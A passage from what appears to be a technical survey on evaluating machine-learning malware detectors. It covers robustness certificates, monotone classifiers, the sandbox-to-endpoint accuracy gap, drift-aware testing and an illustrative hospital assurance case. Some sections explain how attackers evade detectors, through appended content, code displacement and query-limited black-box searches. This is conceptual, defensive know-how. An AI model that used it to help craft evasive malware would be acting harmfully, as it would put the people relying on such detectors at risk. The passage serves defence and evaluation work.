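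Voting over many copies of each file is slow. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at a deletion probability of 95% took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes, or 0.02 seconds per file, for ordinary classification. On VTFeed, with different hardware and a deletion probability of 97%, it took more than a minute per file. The software was not optimised, and a product that needed only a decision could skip the 4,000 copies used for the certificate. It would still have to classify 1,000 copies of each file, which would be slow for a layer that is supposed to clear most programs in a fraction of a second.

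### A hundred bytes or a megabyte

An attacker who adds an ordinary 100,000-byte image to a program makes 100,000 insertions, more than 700 times the certified radius in the worked example. Adding the image takes little effort and does not affect what the program does. Edit distance counts every byte equally, but a malware author may find it easier to change a thousand bytes of padding than one byte of an instruction.

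Huang and colleagues compare their certificate with published attacks. Two attacks that alter only file headers typically make fewer than 128 edits, so the certificate gives reasonable protection against them. Other attacks change tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. To show that small changes also matter, the team ran a commercial set of signature rules on some of the VTFeed files. In 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule, so a small edit could evade most of these rules. This is a good reason to worry about signatures, but it does not show that attackers will keep their changes small when they target a neural network.

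A higher deletion probability p cannot solve the problem. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying changes to r bytes requires p^r to be at least 0.5, so each copy of an n-byte file keeps at most about 0.69 · n/r bytes on average. To certify changes to 1% of the file, the classifier would have to recognise malware from about 69 bytes, whether the file had 100,000 bytes or 100 million.

In experiments, RS-Del did provide some protection beyond its certified radius, though this protection is not guaranteed. The tests used six published attacks, four of which made far more edits than the certificate covers. Four of the six succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the ordinary model. The success rate of the displacement attack, which moves instructions to other parts of the file, was 20 percentage points lower.

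The certificate also does not apply directly to behavioural detectors, because a program cannot run with 99.5% of its file deleted. A developer could instead delete entries from a recorded trace, which Huang and colleagues suggest as future work. Edits would then be counted in API calls, and a short loop in the program can add thousands of calls.

### One vote per chunk

A certificate can cover much larger changes if it assumes they are all in one place. DRSM (Saha et al., 2024) divides the file into chunks of fixed size, classifies each chunk separately and takes a vote. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) groups DRSM with RS-Del and related work by Gibert et al. as smoothing methods whose guarantees cover changes to a file's bytes only up to a limited size.

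Suppose a file has 100 chunks of 20,000 bytes each, of which 80 vote for malware and 20 for benign. An attacker has to change 30 of the malware votes to make the vote a tie. A patch, a continuous block of overwritten bytes, can start and end in the middle of a chunk, so it must be longer than 28 chunks to affect 30. The file therefore keeps its label under any patch of up to 560,000 bytes. This guarantee has no probability of failure because it doesn't rely on random sampling.

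Appended content leaves the original 80 votes unchanged and can only add new ones. If the appended bytes start a new chunk and the detector reads the whole file, the attacker needs 60 new chunks, or about 1.2 million bytes, to produce a tie. But an attacker who can overwrite bytes anywhere might need to change only 30, one in each of 30 chunks. Inserting a single byte near the beginning shifts all the later bytes relative to the chunk boundaries, so nearly every chunk changes slightly and the vote no longer provides any guarantee.

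Huang and colleagues criticise DRSM, arguing that few studies of malware evasion assume an attacker limited to patches and that many published attacks could easily break the defence. They also note that DRSM pads or trims each file to a fixed length, and trimming leaves the end of a long file unexamined.

A vote of 80 to 20 may also be optimistic, because MalConv's designers got poor results from models trained on chunks. Larger chunks contain more evidence, but there are fewer of them, so a patch of the same size affects a larger share of the votes.

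### Evidence that cannot be outweighed

Monotone detectors, whose scores never fall when someone adds content, have no size limit for additions. If S is the set of features found in a program and A any set of added features,

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S).

A program that scores above the threshold therefore remains above it, whether the attacker adds one feature or a million.

The earlier dilution example had four suspicious calls scoring +3 each and six harmless calls scoring −1 each. If the detector takes the highest score instead of the sum, harmless calls can no longer offset suspicious ones.

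| Program | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware | +6 | 3 |
| Malware with seven more harmless calls | −1 | 3 |
| Backup tool with one suspicious and nine harmless calls | −6 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0, the sum correctly classifies the backup tool as benign but misses the altered malware. The maximum detects the malware but wrongly flags the backup tool. The maximum also doesn't depend on how often a suspicious call occurs, so four such calls count no more than one.

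A detector can use several maxima to distinguish more cases. For example, it could calculate one for signs of encryption and another for signs of contact with unknown servers, then sum them. If each sign scored 3 and the threshold were 4, a program would have to show both signs to be flagged. Adding content to the program still could not lower either maximum.

Another way to make a detector monotone is to forbid negative weights. In a linear model that adds up the weights of the features present, adding a feature then cannot lower the total. Fleshman and colleagues (2018) applied this restriction to linear models and neural networks. According to Herzog and colleagues, the restriction eliminated evasion of the linear models and nearly eliminated evasion of the neural network.

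In a network with several layers, making only the last layer's weights non-negative is not enough, because an added feature could still lower a value in an earlier layer. Herzog and colleagues tested this on DeepDrebin, an Android malware detector. With only the output layer restricted, a white-box attack still succeeded 100% of the time. When all the weights were non-negative, the attack never succeeded, but the detector's F1 score fell from 37.5% to 13.1%.

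The score falls because a monotone detector cannot use evidence that a program is benign. For example, a valid signature from a well-known company cannot reduce suspicion, because an attacker might be able to add something that looks similar. Incer and colleagues (2018) trained monotone boosted trees on yes-or-no features of Windows programs. They reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%, which they regarded as the trade-off for security.

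### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce this cost. It classifies an Android app from text strings that describe its features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls:

1. A general text encoder converts each string into 3,072 numbers, even if the string never occurred in the training data.
2. A small neural network turns these into 200 values, each of which can represent a different kind of evidence.
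3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest value among all the app's strings.
4. A final layer multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them to produce the malware score.

Adding a string cannot lower a maximum, and the final layer cannot turn a higher maximum into a lower score. The earlier network needs no weight restrictions because it processes each string separately, so an added string cannot change the values of the existing ones.

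The experiments used the same collection of Google Play apps as the tests of REPLICANT. Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from the 30 months starting in July 2022. Each month, the detectors received the correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those with the least certain predictions.

Five families of attack inserted up to 100 fragments of benign code into each malicious app. Two chose fragments at random, two used feedback from the detector, and the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues chose the most effective fragments. The table gives the average success rate of the white-box attack on malware that the detector had caught.

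| Detector | F1 without attack | White-box attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the strongest earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |

None of the five attacks ever evaded MalSets. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the design. The guarantee also holds after monthly retraining, because the same restriction applies to the new weights.

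The F1 score is more informative. MalSets scored 14.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier monotone detector, which suggests that much of the usual loss in performance comes from the detectors' design rather than from monotonicity itself. One reason for the improvement is MalSets' text encoder. The other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not occurred in the training year. Missing features are a particular problem for a monotone detector because it must give a benign app at least as high a malware score as a malicious one if the benign app contains all of the malicious app's listed features. Herzog and colleagues found this kind of overlap for 32% of the malware with the fixed list, but only 3% with all strings.

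However, an F1 score of 38.4% is low. If misses and false alarms were equally common, MalSets would detect 38% of malware and 62% of its alarms would be wrong. The 0% success rate covers only malware that MalSets had already detected, and attackers don't need to modify the malware it misses.

The advantage over frequent retraining also depends on the attacker. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app before it reached the detector, and altered apps could be among the 400 labelled each month. The version without the monotone layer then had an F1 score of 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. When the attacker also added enough fragments to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling, that version's score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

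The guarantee covers only additions. A malware writer who removes a suspicious string, or hides it from the extraction software, may lower the score. Herzog and colleagues exclude such changes and describe the removal of malicious features from a working program as an open problem. They tested only one collection of Android apps, and noted that Windows detectors also use features such as byte frequencies, which can fall when content is added.

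MalSets also discards all order. A sequence classifier could preserve some order and still be monotone under certain additions. In MalConv, for example, adding new windows at the end of a file cannot lower the filters' maxima, so the score would be monotone under such additions if the final classifier had only non-negative weights. But content inserted in the middle would shift the later bytes into different windows and could weaken the filters' original responses.

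### Certificates for power readings and other measurements

A small Euclidean distance is a meaningful limit on changes to a numerical series, but it excludes harmless delays. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) derived a certificate for dynamic time warping, which they describe as the first of its kind. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of a recording and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

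The method makes 1,000 copies of the recording, adds random noise to each and uses the median of their scores as the new score. As in RS-Del, the larger the share of copies on the same side of the threshold, the larger the change that is guaranteed not to alter the decision. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 97.7% of all possible copies would score above the threshold, no change that moves the recording by a Euclidean distance of up to r = 1 can remove the alarm.

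Liu's team then had to convert this Euclidean radius into a warping radius. Their version of time warping can pair readings up to four steps apart. The highest and lowest original readings within four steps of each moment form an envelope around the series. A changed reading inside the envelope may add nothing to the warping distance, because it could be a neighbouring reading that arrived early or late. One outside the envelope adds at least its distance from the envelope.

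Let R be the Euclidean size of the largest change that stays inside the envelope, and M the largest change it allows to a single reading. The certified warping radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise.

With r = 1, R = 0.6 and M = 0.3, the warping radius is about 0.55. If R is 1 or more, the certificate guarantees nothing, because time shifts alone could move the series beyond the Euclidean radius.

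A steady signal is easy to certify because its envelope is narrow, but sharp peaks make certification difficult. In the series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, even a limit of one step allows the peak and both its neighbours to change by 5. R is then about 8.7, more than 17 times the standard deviation of the noise, and no practical number of copies could certify a Euclidean radius that large. A power monitor might record such short bursts of activity when malware starts to work.

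Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on public datasets, including spacecraft measurements and water quality. The share of inputs with a certified radius above zero ranged from 11% to 99.86%, and the average radius from 0.011 to 0.351. The highest share came from a credit card fraud detector with an F1 score of only 0.003. A detector can be very consistent while missing almost every anomaly, so a certified share means little without a measure of accuracy.

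In tests with an attack based on time warping, the method did better than a certificate based on Euclidean distance. On one dataset, the attack reduced an undefended detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.08, compared with scores under attack of 0.76 with the Euclidean defence and 0.95 with the new one. But the attacker could make changes with a warping distance of up to 1, well beyond the average certified radius, so the guarantee does not explain most of this protection.

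None of the datasets contained malware, and Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work. The method would suit a device with a regular power trace, such as the pharmaceutical compounder, better than a general-purpose computer. It would have to process 1,000 noisy copies of every segment of the trace it monitors.

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) presents an earlier certificate that measures similarity by summary statistics instead of distance. An altered series counts as similar to the original if statistics such as its mean and standard deviation have changed only slightly. The paper's main theorem concerns the mean of each channel, such as each sensor in a device.

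The procedure adds two kinds of noise to a series many times. One averages zero, and the other shifts the whole channel up or down. If the most common label differs between the two kinds, the procedure issues no certificate. Otherwise, it uses the shares of the two most common labels to calculate the largest shift the certificate allows.

The theorem supports only the claim that the most common label among noisy copies does not change when the noise has a small constant offset. That could cover a badly calibrated power meter, but not malware that spreads the same amount of work over a longer time. Belkhouja and Doppa interpret the result more broadly, as a guarantee for every series whose mean is close enough to the original, which cannot be true of a useful classifier in general. The series 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a mean of 1, but a power monitor may need to distinguish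 a brief burst from a steady load. If it gives them different labels, even keeping the mean unchanged cannot guarantee the same label.

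## What test scores show about a detector in use

An attack's success rate does not show how much unaltered malware a detector catches. Anyone who relies on a detector needs to know three quantities, which are easy to confuse:

- Benchmark accuracy is the detector's performance on a collection of programs that researchers have assembled, usually from public sources.
- Accuracy in use is its performance on the programs that actually reach it on customers' machines.
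- Accuracy under manipulation is its performance on malware that someone has altered to evade it.

### From the sandbox to the endpoint

Kaya and colleagues compared the benchmark accuracy of behavioural detectors with their accuracy in use. Their endpoint data consisted of about a million traces that a security company's product had recorded on customers' Windows machines in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malware. The product recorded only programs that its earlier layers could not classify, so the malicious traces came from real infections.

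The team also collected sandbox traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. All the training programs had first appeared before April 2018 and all the test programs after that.

They tested three detectors. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace and passes the counts to a neural network. The other two follow the designs of Neurlux and Nebula, the sequence classifiers described earlier. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, using the better of the two sandboxes for each figure.

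| Training traces | Test traces | Pair counts | Neurlux design | Nebula design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

The detector that uses the least information about order did best on endpoint traces. Sequence models could still be worthwhile there, because the endpoint training data contained only about 500 malicious programs and a more complex model may need more.

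The endpoint figures are somewhat inflated. Kaya's team trained many versions of each detector and reported the average of the 20 that did best on the test data, because they had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing versions. A vendor with only sandbox traces would have to choose a version by its sandbox performance, and versions chosen that way detected between 4.5% and 14.2% of the endpoint malware.

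### Hard samples, varying traces and a false clue

Signatures and static models filter out the easy cases before programs reach the behavioural layer. To measure this effect alone, Kaya's team kept the sandbox traces but changed the mix of malware families in the test set to match the mix on endpoints. The pair-counting detector's detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. One reason is generic malware, which antivirus products cannot assign to a known family. It made up 23.8% of endpoint malware but only 4.8% of sandbox malware, and the detector caught just 38.4% of it even in the sandbox.

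The remaining harmless programs are also hard to classify. Microsoft, though a trusted company, was the most common publisher of benign programs in the endpoint test set. Nearly all of its files were Windows Defender updates, which make sensitive changes to the machine. The detector gave these updates an average malware score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for benign traces.

Kaya and colleagues also measured the effect of discarding borderline files, a common practice. They defined these as files flagged by at least one but fewer than 20 antivirus products. Discarding them would have removed 27.7% of the endpoint test set and raised the endpoint-trained detector's rate from 49.5% to 66.9% without improving the detector.

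Programs also behave differently on different machines. The launcher for Roblox, a gaming platform, created a log file in one sandbox and then stopped, probably because it had no internet access. On users' machines, it downloaded game files or started a game, depending on what the user clicked. Neither sandbox recorded the start of a game, so a detector trained on their traces had no example of this harmless behaviour.

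A sandbox can also introduce misleading clues. In one of the two sandboxes, about 3% of the programs interacted with the music service Spotify, and all of those programs were malware. Kaya and colleagues believe that the operator installed Spotify to make the sandbox look like an ordinary computer, and that malware which attaches itself to other programs then infected Spotify. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat contact with Spotify as a sign of malware. On endpoints, 0.2% of programs interacted with Spotify, and none of them were malicious. The team found more than 100 such clues.

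Trace length is another false clue. Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early, so very short sandbox traces mostly come from malware, and the detector learned to give them high scores. On endpoints, short traces are no more likely to be malicious than others. The team compared malware families whose traces were shorter in the sandbox than on endpoints, a sign of sandbox evasion, with families whose traces were longer in the sandbox. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8% of the apparently evasive malware and 83.0% of the rest, so evasion made malware easier to detect in the benchmark. On endpoints, the rates were 20.4% and 23.3%, although these figures cover only 169 programs in total.

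### Modest gains from better training

Kaya and colleagues tried several remedies on the pair-counting detector. For training on sandbox traces, they matched the mix of malware families to the one on endpoints, which raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. They then trained the detector to represent two traces of the same program similarly, by minimising

ordinary loss − α · average of cos(enc(x₁), enc(x₂)).

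Here x₁ and x₂ are traces of one program from two environments, and enc(x) is the list of numbers the encoder produces for a trace x. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and α sets how much this similarity counts. The aim is to make the detector ignore features peculiar to one sandbox. Detection rose to about 22%.

For training on endpoint traces, the team replaced the yes-or-no labels with soft labels. If d antivirus products flag a program, its label is

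y = min((d/20)^0.75, 1).

With soft labels, a program that six antivirus products flag gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so training penalizes the detector less for giving it a low score. This matters for programs such as those from Roblox. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data counted as malware under the usual rule, which requires flags from more than five products. Soft labels and the similarity term together raised the detection rate from 49.5% to about 52%. The test set had roughly 400 malicious programs, so the gain is about nine programs and could be due to chance.

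The team also let a sandbox-trained detector abstain from classifying unfamiliar traces. The detector abstained on 68% of the malicious endpoint traces and 46% of the benign ones, and it detected 25.6% of the remaining malware.

More endpoint data may help more than any of these methods. Detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the team trained on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint programs. Security companies have much larger collections, so 49% may underestimate what they can achieve. But the detectors in these tests received complete traces, recorded until the program ended, while a detector that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts files would have only part of the trace.

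### How a random split uses the future

The loss of accuracy between sandbox and endpoint appears as soon as a vendor deploys the detector. Drift, the change over time in the programs a detector scans, reduces accuracy more gradually. Many published tests do not show this decline because researchers ignore the dates of the programs. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide a collection at random into ten parts, regardless of date, then train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on every part.

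Suppose a collection contains 40 malicious programs from one year. The 20 programs from January to June all belong to family A. Of the 20 from July to December, ten belong to family A and ten to a new family, B. Suppose also that a detector recognises a program only if it has trained on another member of the same family.

A random split into two halves almost certainly puts members of both families in the training half, so the detector recognises all 20 test programs. But that 100% score depends on examples of family B, which did not exist at the end of June, when the vendor needed the detector. A detector trained only on the programs available by then recognises only ten of the 20 later programs.

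Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training program must be older than every test program.
- Benign and malicious programs must come from the same period. Otherwise, the detector can separate them by age, for example by whether they use newly introduced functions.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use.

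They applied these rules to Android detectors, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 score of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. On the new collection, which had a realistic share of malware but was split at random into training and test sets, MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, it scored 0.32. On the same two tests, DREBIN, the linear classifier described earlier, fell from 0.91 to 0.58.

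To summarise performance over time, they average the monthly scores. If f(k) is the score in month k and N the number of months, the area under time is

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] · sum of (f(k) + f(k+1))/2 for k = 1 to N − 1.

Resistance to drift can be measured by averaging the scores for each pair of consecutive months, then averaging the results. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. By this measure, a deep network that used the same features as DREBIN resisted drift best over two years, scoring 0.64 compared with DREBIN's 0.58.

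Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the collection to 259,230 apps in the extended version of *TESSERACT* and continued the test until 2018. The table compares scores from random splits with the area under time for each year after training on apps from 2014. DeepDrebin is the deep network in the table.

| Detector | Random splits | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
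| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The network was ahead only in the second year. Over all four years, the network scored 0.49 and DREBIN scored 0.50, so the apparent advantage of deep learning depended on when the test ended.

Neither detector was retrained during these four years, whereas a vendor would update its model regularly. Kan and colleagues also found less drift for Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures do not apply directly to those files. Drift on Windows can still be severe. For example, MalConv's score fell sharply on later Windows files in EXE-Bench.

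Antivirus verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle, so training a detector on today's verdicts for old files also gives it information that no vendor had at the time. Kaya's team looked for verdicts issued before April 2018, but found them for only about 24% of the endpoint training programs. The error is probably small here, since the labels they used agreed with recent verdicts for 97% of those programs.

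### Common errors in security experiments

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common errors, including ignoring time order. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90%, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73%, the model had used information that would not be available in practice. More than half of the papers relied on unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory or did not adequately consider attacks on the model. The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

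Arp and colleagues show how two of these errors can combine. They trained Android detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The detection rate of one detector, DREBIN, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Google Play's web address had been one of its five strongest signs of a benign app, so it had partly learned to recognise the store instead of the malware.

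Accuracy reflected little of this fall, dropping only from 99.4% to 98.0%. With ten benign apps for every malicious one, even a detector that called every app benign would be 90.9% accurate.

Complex models also need to be compared with a simple one. When Arp's team re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that searches source code for security flaws, a linear classifier got better results on the same data. Similarly, in the comparison on endpoint traces, the two more complex designs performed worse than pair counts.

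Some errors are hard to avoid even for researchers who know about them. Arp and colleagues warn against choosing a model's settings on the test data, but Kaya's team openly did so because they had too little malware. Arp and colleagues also say that researchers must not remove programs with uncertain labels from a test set. Both *TESSERACT* studies left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, which made up about 13% of the original study's source collection and 9% of the later study's. If these apps are harder to classify, as borderline files were on endpoints, even the scores from time-ordered tests are too high.

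### A protocol for testing a detector

These findings suggest a test that measures accuracy in use and under manipulation together:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Train the detector only on programs and labels available by then, test it on later programs and report the results for each month. If the vendor plans regular updates, include them in the test on the same schedule.
2. Run the product's earlier layers on the test programs and pass on only what they cannot resolve. Record behaviour on machines like those the detector will protect, and keep the borderline programs.
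3. Set the threshold before the test, using older data, to reach a low false positive rate that the user can tolerate. Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate that the test actually produces.
4. Let attackers who know the defence alter the same malicious programs, check that the altered programs still work, and report both detection rates side by side at the same threshold.

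The third step requires many benign programs. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 of them, even if none causes a false alarm. Kaya and colleagues had about 8,100 in their endpoint test set, which is enough to measure a rate of 1% fairly well. At a rate of 0.01%, the expected number of false alarms in that set would be less than one.

The fourth step needs a common denominator. If a detector catches a share D of unaltered malware and an attack succeeds on a share A of what it catches, then

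detection rate under attack = D · (1 − A),

because the attacker can leave the missed malware unaltered. For a detector that catches 49% on endpoints, an attack that succeeded on a fifth of the detected programs would leave a detection rate of about 39%. A report that gave only the failure rate of the attack, 80%, would make the detector seem twice as good.

Kaya and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so nobody knows the real value of A for their detectors. MalSets is an Android detector whose score cannot fall when someone adds content. Its tests came closer to the protocol because they followed time order and reported results with and without attacks, but they used a public collection of apps and did not place the detector behind the other layers of a product.

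### What independent laboratories measure

Customers can consult commercial laboratory tests as well as research papers. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) covered 20 security products and 10,000 recent malware samples. The laboratory runs the malicious files on the test system. The test's report page, *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), lists cloud access, product updates and a false alarm test among the conditions.

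A second series exposes products to live malware online and evaluates every layer of protection, from blocking a web address to stopping the program when it runs (AV-Comparatives, *Consumer Real-World Protection Test Factsheet Feb-Mar 2026*, 2026). The main criterion is whether a threat could alter the test system (AV-Comparatives, *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, 2026).

These tests meet the time-order requirement better than most research does, because the laboratory tests the product the vendor is supplying at the time. However, vendors may already have recent samples in their databases, in which case the result reflects detection of known files as well as the ability to recognise new ones.

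Testing the complete product is also right for a customer, who needs to know whether the machine stays safe. But it cannot show how good the classifier is. Kaya and colleagues note that industry tests routinely report detection of more than 99% of malware, and this is compatible with a weak last layer. If the earlier layers stop 95% of malware and the behavioural detector catches 49% of the rest, the product stops

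0.95 + 0.05 · 0.49 = 97.5%.

Replacing the behavioural detector with one that caught only 17% would lower the share of attempts blocked by only 1.6 percentage points, from 97.5% to 95.9%. But the number of infections would rise by more than 60%, from 2.5% to 4.1% of attempts.

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) treats the ability to recognise clean files as part of a product's reliability, and the testing lab lowers the awards of products with many false alarms. This discourages vendors from blocking everything suspicious. However, each product runs at its own threshold, so the tests do not compare detection at one fixed false positive rate. A good result on widely used clean files is also weak evidence of how a product will handle the specialised programs in a hospital laboratory.

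Small differences between products' test scores mean little. *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, a discussion on the MalwareTips forum, gives second-hand figures for 400 test cases. Microsoft Defender reportedly blocked 99% with no false alarms, and an ESET product blocked 98.5% with two false alarms. If the figures are right, Defender blocked two more threats than the ESET product.

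These tests fall furthest short of the protocol on manipulation. AV-Comparatives tests targeted attacks separately. In 2026, it tested seven consumer and six business products against 15 such attacks, five of which used a framework built for the purpose with the help of AI. Using the same attacks on every product helps compare them, but it does not replace an adaptive attack on each one. Fifteen attacks are also very few, so even if they were a fair sample of targeted attacks, a product that stopped all 15 could still miss about 18% of similar ones.

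## Assurance of a deployed detector against input manipulation

Before a hospital relies on a malware detector, it needs to know what would happen in its own blood laboratory if an altered program got through, or if the detector blocked a program the laboratory depends on. Tests by the vendor or an independent tester cannot show this on their own, because the consequences also depend on the hospital's network, staff and backups. An assurance case combines all this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use and against a stated threat.

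An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and stated doubts. Suppose a hospital claims that it can restore a laboratory computer within an hour. Its evidence is three drills, which took 42, 51 and 58 minutes. The argument is that the drills support the claim because they used the same backups, equipment and staff as a real recovery would. The doubts are reasons the claim might still be false. For example, each drill involved one computer in the daytime, but ransomware could disable 40 computers at night.

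The hospital must decide how to handle each doubt. It can run a larger drill at night, narrow its claim to one computer during working hours, or accept the risk and record who accepted it.

### The claim and the assumed attacker

The following case is for an imaginary hospital in the European Union, and its figures are illustrative. The main claim is:

*Neither malware on the office and ward computers nor the detector itself will stop the laboratory from reporting urgent blood results for more than one hour.*

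This claim is about harm to patients, so it covers missed malware, false alarms and faulty updates. A detector that catches 99% of malware could still fail to support the claim if the remaining 1% can spread freely to the laboratory. A hospital with a weaker detector might still support it by keeping the laboratory's computers separate from the others.

The claim means little without a description of the attacker. The hospital makes these assumptions:

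| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Product | The attacker has bought a copy, can extract the model on the endpoint and can test programs against it without limit |
| Vendor's cloud | The attacker receives verdicts but no scores, and the vendor limits submissions |
| Hospital | An employee runs the attacker's program from an account without administrator rights |
| Vendor's internal systems | The attacker cannot change the training data or the updates |
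| Budget | Two skilled people, one month and €20,000 |

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from NIST (2025), defines gray-box attacks as those between the white-box and black-box extremes. The hypothetical attacker fits this definition, knowing almost everything about the endpoint model but very little about the cloud layers. Few criminals may know this much, but NIST explains that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

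The assumptions also limit the scope of the assurance case. An attacker who controlled the vendor's updates could switch the detector off, and the case contains no evidence against that threat.

### Evidence for each part of the claim

The main claim depends on five smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The product's layers together catch at least 75% of altered malware | Attacks on the complete product at the hospital's threshold | A better attack may exist |
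| Malware on an office computer cannot reach the laboratory | Exercises that start from an infected office computer | Someone may have added a network connection since |
| The detector will not stop laboratory software | Tests with the exact programs the laboratory runs | The next update may change the result |
| Urgent testing can continue without the computers | Timed drills, including at night | A real incident may last longer than a drill |
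| The evidence still applies | Version records, monitoring and repeated tests | Conditions may change between tests |

The hospital cannot collect all this evidence alone. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the work between developers and system operators, in this case the vendor and the hospital. Operators have to test a system before deployment, with the developers' support, and developers should share the findings of their own tests.

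For the first claim, suppose independent testers follow the protocol from the previous section and the complete product misses 60 of 300 altered programs. The miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%, which barely supports the claim. But if the 300 programs were all variants of ten originals, they would provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated programs.

A robustness certificate could strengthen this claim, but only for input changes within the certificate's limit. Most other defences are unproven. NIST notes that developers generally adopt them because they seem to work in practice, and that new attacks may defeat them. The hospital therefore has to state a date and an attack budget with its 75% claim.

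### Two layers that miss the same programs

Suppose the vendor has tested each layer separately. The static model missed 40% of altered programs and the behavioural model missed 50%. The two layers together miss 0.4 · 0.5 = 20% only if their failures are independent. The table shows what can happen with 100 altered programs.

| Relation between the failures | Static model misses | Behavioural model misses | Both miss |
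|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 40 | 50 | 40 |

In general, if the layers miss shares a and b, the share c that both miss is in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

If 40% of the programs evade the static model and 50% evade the behavioural model, between 0% and 40% evade both. At 40%, the behavioural model adds no protection against these attacks, because it misses every program that the static model misses. If the rates were 60% and 70%, at least 30% of the programs would evade both models, because the two rates add up to 130%.

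The quantity that matters is how often the behavioural model fails on the programs that the static model missed:

c = a · (share of the static model's misses that the behavioural model also misses).

In the test of 300 programs, the static model missed 120 and the behavioural model missed 60 of those 120, so c was 20%. A different attack could leave each model's overall miss rate unchanged but get 105 of the 120 past the behavioural model. The product would then miss 35% of programs, so the claim of 75% detection would be false.

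Both models are likely to miss the same altered programs if they learned from the same antivirus verdicts, or if the attacker chose alterations that lower both scores. An alteration meant to evade one layer can also make another more likely to catch the program. In OBELISK, content added to mislead the static model sometimes triggered a signature. Testing each layer separately doesn't show how many programs evade both, so testers have to run the same altered programs through both layers together and include attacks that target the pair.

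Combining layers can also raise the false positive rate. If either layer can block a program and each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. A joint test therefore needs benign programs as well, especially the laboratory's own.

### Limits on queries and exposed scores

Operating controls are measures that the vendor or hospital applies while the detector is in use. Query limits, for example, address the risk that an attacker will use the detector's outputs to find a program that evades it.

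NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, from decision-based attacks, which use only its label. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change to a malicious program lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.88. An attacker who can see the scores learns that the change helped and can build on it. An attacker who can see only the label gets "malware" both times and learns much less.

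Hiding a detector's scores slows an attacker's search for an input that evades it but does not prevent the search. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, although this figure is not specific to malware. If a vendor allows 50 submissions per account per day, 1,000 queries take 20 days from one account but only one day from 20 accounts.

ETSI requires developers to control attacks made through any API that gives outside customers access to a model, and suggests rate limits as one method. The hospital should not count such limits as protection for the endpoint model, because the attacker can run that model offline.

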